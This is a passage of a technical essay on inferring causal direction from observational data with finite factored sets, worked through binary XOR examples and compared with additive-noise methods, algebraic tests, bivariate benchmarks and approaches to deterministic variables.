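3. None of them is in H(Z), so H(V₁) ⊆ H(V₂).

Mayer proves the lemma for any group operation, such as XOR or multiplication of positive numbers. The proof requires only that Z and V₂ together determine V₁. If Z is not constant, V₁ is strictly before V₂, because Z is a function of V₁ and V₂ and H(Z) is disjoint from H(V₁), so H(V₂) must also contain H(Z).

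Garrabrant used the same argument in 2021 for strings of two bits. If the first bit is structurally independent of whether the bits match, and the bits sometimes match and sometimes differ, then the first bit comes strictly before the second.

Lemma 9.4 derives causation from this order by assuming that each observed variable depends on its own noise term. The noise term of V₁ is in H(V₁) and therefore in H(V₂). This term appears only in the equation for V₁, so V₂ can depend on it only through a chain of arrows from V₁.

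### A binary example

Let V₁ be 1 with probability 0.3, let N be 1 with probability 0.2, and let V₂ = V₁ XOR N. The joint probabilities are:

| | V₂ = 0 | V₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| V₁ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The derived variable V₁ XOR V₂ is 1 when the two variables differ. They differ with probability 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.2 when V₁ is 0, and 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 when V₁ is 1, so V₁ is independent of V₁ XOR V₂. V₂ is not independent of it, because the variables differ with probability 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, when V₂ is 0, and 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37, when V₂ is 1. If the distribution is in general position, V₁ therefore comes strictly before V₂.

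The stairwell fits Garrabrant's second example, which orders three variables. Suppose a researcher records only the downstairs switch D, the light L and the sensor reading S. The researcher can work out the position of the upstairs switch U from whether D and L differ. D is independent of U, and both are independent of S given L, but each is dependent on S when L is not given. L does not determine S. Garrabrant proved that in every model with these structural independences and dependences, D comes strictly before L, and L strictly before S. A causal graph over D, L and S could not determine the order, because D → L → S and D ← L ← S imply the same independences.

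The two-bit argument shows that D comes before L. To show that L comes before S, Garrabrant uses the fact that D and S share a factor. Given L, S doesn't depend on any factor in the history of L, so the shared factor can affect S only by changing L. Every other factor in the history of L can also change L, and therefore S.

### When the independence is a coincidence

The joint distribution in the binary example also fits models in which V₁ does not cause V₂. In one of them, V₂ is a factor that is 1 with probability 0.38, and two more factors give the value of V₁. The first gives V₁ when V₂ is 0 and is 1 with probability 0.097. The second gives V₁ when V₂ is 1 and is 1 with probability 0.632.

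In another model, neither variable causes the other. V₁ is 1 when hidden factors M and A are both 1, and V₂ is 1 when M and B are both 1. With probabilities of 0.475 for M, 0.632 for A and 0.8 for B, this model produces the same four joint probabilities. Lee and Spekkens (2015) analyse models of this form in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*.

In both alternatives, V₁ is independent of V₁ XOR V₂ only because the factors have exactly the right probabilities. The table shows the effect of changing one probability.

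| Model | Change | Chance that V₁ and V₂ differ if V₁ = 0 | If V₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ causes V₂ | V₁ is 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 20% | 20% |
| V₂ causes V₁ | V₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.38 | 29% | 13% |
| Hidden common cause | M is 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.475 | 28% | 20% |

The inference therefore depends entirely on the assumption of general position, which strong completeness supports. Data from a second population, where V₁ is either more common or rarer, would provide a direct check.

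One can also treat the independence as limited evidence. The causal model with a single noise term has two adjustable probabilities, and each alternative has three. If the simpler model and an alternative fit 1,000 observations equally well, the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation, favours the simpler one by a factor of about √1,000, or 32. A researcher with strong reasons to expect a common cause could still reasonably prefer that explanation.

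This evidence favours the model with a single noise term, but not the graph V₁ → V₂ in general. The 2024 construction translates that graph into a space with three factors, two of which give the value of V₂ for V₁ = 0 and for V₁ = 1. The independence is a coincidence in that space too.

We can sometimes tell from the data that an independence is a coincidence. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are unrelated and V₂ is a fair coin. As in the earlier XOR example, V₁ is then independent of V₁ XOR V₂, so Mayer's premise holds but his conclusion is false. But V₁ is also independent of V₂. If both independences were structural, H(V₁) would be contained in H(V₂) and disjoint from it, so it would be empty and V₁ would be constant. So at least one of the independences must be a coincidence.

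The data do not determine which one. If V₁ is a message bit and V₂ is its encryption with a fair key bit, the joint distribution is the same, but V₁ does cause V₂. A similar problem arises if V₁ is fair and V₂ = V₁ XOR N with a biased N. Then V₁ and V₂ are each independent of V₁ XOR V₂, and the argument would put each strictly before the other. In all these cases, it is sensible to draw no conclusion about direction.

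### Variables without their own noise

Mayer's statement of Example 9.3 does not mention the assumption that each variable has its own noise. The proof needs this assumption, but only for the proposed cause. The argument therefore still shows that the downstairs switch is a cause of the stairwell light, because the switch has its own noise, even though the light does not.

The argument fails for the light and the sensor. Whether the sensor errs, L XOR S, is independent of L, so the light comes before the sensor reading in structural time. Now suppose the sensor reads both switches through separate wires and computes what the light should be, without detecting any light. The factored space is the same, so L still comes before S. But replacing the bulb with a dead one would not change the reading, so the light does not cause it.

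Lee and Spekkens prove that whenever one of two observed variables causes the other, a model with only hidden common causes can produce the same distributions. In the binary example, this model has V₁ = M and V₂ = M XOR N, so V₁ is an exact copy of the common cause. Mayer's noise assumption excludes this model, but we cannot tell from observations of V₁ and V₂ whether the assumption is true. The assumption also rules out derived variables as causes, although factored spaces were meant to handle them.

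An experiment would determine the causal direction. In the binary example, if V₁ causes V₂, setting V₁ to 0 or 1 makes V₂ equal 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, respectively. Otherwise, that probability stays at 0.38. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that interventions should take precedence over independence tests, partly because effects along different paths can cancel out in observational data. They show that interventions can identify the causal structure under a weaker assumption that allows such cancellations.

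### Additive noise and algebraic tests

Researchers were inferring causal direction from two variables before Garrabrant's work. In *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009) look for a function f such that V₂ = f(V₁) + N, with N independent of V₁. If such a function exists in only one direction, they infer that direction, because they consider the simpler explanation more likely. They do this for whole numbers and for cyclic values such as months, where addition wraps around.

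For two binary variables with addition modulo 2, this is the same test as Mayer's. Factored spaces justify it differently, through general position. If f is one-to-one, N and V₂ determine V₁, so Lemma 9.5's argument puts V₁ before V₂. The justification is weaker if f is not one-to-one. For example, if V₂ = V₁² + N, then N and V₂ determine only V₁², so the argument puts the absolute value of V₁ before V₂ but gives no order for the sign of V₁.

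Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 random whole-number models with 1,000 observations each. Their method found the right direction in 89.9 per cent of cases and never chose the wrong one. In the rest, it accepted both directions or rejected both. Their theory explains why accepting both is rare. In the cyclic case, this happens, for example, when the noise is uniform, or when the cause is uniform and f is one-to-one and linear, as with the fair coins above.

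Lee and Spekkens derive exact conditions that a joint distribution must meet to come from a given model of two binary variables. They write each joint probability as a polynomial in the probabilities of the hidden factors, then use computer algebra to eliminate those factors' probabilities. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that V₁ = i and V₂ = j. The table applies three of their conditions to the binary example.

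| Model | Condition | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₂ = V₁ XOR N | p₀₀p₁₀ = p₀₁p₁₁ | 0.0336 | 0.0336 |
| V₁ = V₂ XOR N | p₀₀p₀₁ = p₁₀p₁₁ | 0.0784 | 0.0144 |
| V₁ and V₂ unrelated | p₀₀p₁₁ = p₀₁p₁₀ | 0.1344 | 0.0084 |

Only the first model fits. But the model with hidden factors M, A and B requires only that p₀₀p₁₁ > p₀₁p₁₀, which is true of any positively correlated pair. So if we allow three hidden factors, the data no longer determine the direction without a further assumption, such as general position.

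Their method also covers models without additive noise, such as V₂ = V₁ · N, where V₂ can be 1 only if V₁ is 1. The only condition is p₀₁ = 0, but the reverse model, in which V₁ is 1 whenever V₂ or a noise term is 1, has the same condition, so the direction remains unknown. Using these conditions partly carries out Garrabrant's suggestion to infer structure directly from a distribution instead of from a list of independences.

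On real data, methods for two variables are right more often than chance but make many mistakes. The usual benchmark is the Tübingen dataset of 108 pairs with a known direction, such as altitude and temperature. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes it as the only widely accepted real-world dataset for this task. Two additive-noise tests in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) found the right direction for 54.1 and 66.3 per cent of 98 pairs. *FoundCause* (2026) introduces a pretrained model that was right on 78 of 102 pairs (76.5 per cent), compared with 50 for DirectLiNGAM, an older method for linear relationships.

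These percentages are hard to compare across papers. *One Ruler* (2026) reports that published results use between 95 and 108 pairs and differ in how they weight pairs and treat undecided ones. One method's published accuracy of 82.4 per cent covered only the pairs it had decided. When it had to decide every pair, its accuracy was 77.2 per cent.

A high score may also reflect a peculiarity of the dataset. According to *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026), the causes in the Tübingen pairs are more often discrete than the effects. A measure that compares only the complexity of the two variables, ignoring how they are related, scores 73 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

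The benchmark is also of little use for binary variables like those in the example above. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) excludes pairs that contain a binary variable, and one method in the *FoundCause* comparison fails on three such pairs. Mayer presents his example as a toy setting and does not test it on data.

### Deterministic relations among many variables

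With more variables, the standard approach is the PC algorithm, which removes the arrow between two variables whenever it finds a condition that makes them independent. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains why this fails for a chain X → Y → Z where Y is a function of X. The algorithm removes every arrow to Z, although Z depends on both X and Y.

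Nearly deterministic relationships cause similar trouble. *CasualSynth* (2026) tested the PC algorithm on 1,000 samples from ALARM, a standard simulated network for monitoring patients. Many of the errors involved nearly deterministic variables that describe mechanical ventilation. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) predicts near-determinism wherever measurements are almost copies of one another, as at neighbouring points on a climate grid.

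Researchers have developed several ways to handle deterministic variables. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes work going back to 1996, when Scheines and colleagues removed these variables. Later methods detect them and adjust the independence tests, but still cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences.

A newer method, causal-learn's *DGES*, first searches for groups in which one variable is a function of the others, then accounts for them when scoring possible graphs. It finds these groups from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. An eigenvalue of zero indicates a linear relationship, so this step alone would not detect that the stairwell light is the XOR of the switches.

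*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) addresses XOR by testing groups of variables together instead of only in pairs. This can reveal that two fair switches jointly determine a light, even though the light is independent of each switch. Inference that assumes general position cannot use this case, because no factored space has exactly those independences. The two approaches therefore have different strengths, but no shared benchmark compares them. *TCD-Arena* (2026), which tests how time-series methods perform when their assumptions are violated, covers effects that cancel out but leaves deterministic and XOR relationships to future versions.

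### What a practical method still lacks

A practical method would first have to choose which derived variables to test. Two variables with ten values each have 100 joint outcomes, which can be partitioned in about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ ways, and each partition is a possible derived variable. Peters and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem when they search for f, since 20 values of the cause and 16 of the effect allow 2⁸⁰ functions. They start by mapping each value of the cause to its most common effect, then change one value of f at a time to make the noise as independent of the cause as possible. In one simulation with about 11 billion possible functions, this method found the right one after trying about 100.

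With continuous variables, testing every derived variable would lead to contradictions. For example, each person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height by construction. If taller people are heavier at every percentile, this percentile and the weight together determine the height, so the argument of Lemma 9.5 puts height before weight. But the same argument applied to each person's height percentile among people of the same weight puts weight before height.

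The two independences cannot both be structural, so a distribution like this is never in general position for all derived variables at once, whereas in a finite space almost every distribution is. The percentiles are independent because we defined them using the observed distribution. A method for continuous data would therefore have to limit the derived variables in advance, for instance to sums and differences. Even that may not be enough, because if V₁ and V₂ are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, then V₂ − 0.6V₁ is independent of V₁, and V₁ − 0.6V₂ is independent of V₂.

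A separate difficulty is that more data can make the inference worse when independence is only approximate. Suppose V₁ causes V₂, but the two differ 20 per cent of the time when V₁ is 0 and 22 per cent when it is 1. With 1,000 observations, a researcher would usually miss the difference between these rates and correctly infer that V₁ comes first. With 100,000, the researcher would almost certainly detect it and have to withdraw that conclusion.

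Peters and colleagues tested their method on measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish. With 1,000 animals, it correctly inferred that sex affects size and not the reverse. As they added more animals, the data eventually contradicted the additive model in both directions, though much more slowly in the correct one. With 1,000 daily temperatures from a German town, they had to reject the model in both directions between month and temperature, but the p-value was about 10⁻⁴ for the correct direction and 10⁻¹³ for the wrong one. They suggest preferring the direction that fits less badly. The theory of factored spaces has no corresponding rule, because histories either overlap or do not.

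The search over models remains a problem. Garrabrant left open in 2021 whether the order is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always infer it from the independences and dependences, and whether any such algorithm is efficient. In his two examples, the proof takes a few lines for two bits and over a page for three, which suggests that the difficulty grows quickly.

Lee and Spekkens have some evidence that small models are enough in a related problem. They catalogued the sets of distributions over two binary variables that models with up to four hidden bits can produce. They found no new sets when they checked many models with five hidden bits, but they have no proof that the catalogue is complete. The catalogue also concerns distributions, not the order of variables. They doubt that their approach would scale to more variables, since the algebra it relies on can require exponential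 memory.

Garrabrant also proposed allowing for a filter that hides some outcomes from the observer, which would weaken the inference. Suppose V₁ is one coin, V₂ is a noisy reading of a second coin, and someone keeps only the records in which the two coins match. In those records, V₂ is a noisy reading of V₁, so the argument implies that V₁ is before V₂, even though the two variables are independent without the filter.

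In January 2023, David Reber asked on LessWrong whether anyone was working on an efficient algorithm to find dozens or hundreds of causal variables in data. His question, *using finite factored sets for causal representation*, is about causal representation learning, which tries to find the causal variables themselves in raw data such as images. He wanted to learn objects and physics from video, or identify concepts inside a language model. He also asked whether ideas from factored sets could improve existing methods.

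The only answer was Mayer's comment, mentioned earlier, about his work on decidability and his plans for efficient methods. He expected to publish his results as "Logical Time Theory" within about a month. He did not say how existing methods might use the theory. When a reader asked why anyone would need uncountable sets, he replied that the world is probably infinite in some respects. He wanted a theorem showing that enough data still brings us close to the truth, as the law of large numbers does for averages.

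His later paper extends the theory to infinite spaces but contains no such result for finite samples, which would be needed for data such as images. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so even a very large dataset will rarely contain the same image twice. A researcher therefore cannot estimate the probability of each image and then test every variable defined on the set of images. The method would have to generate a manageable number of derived variables, such as the positions of objects, and test independence only among those. Mayer hopes that further study of structural causal models will yield more examples like his two-variable one, and eventually a set of axioms for such inferences.
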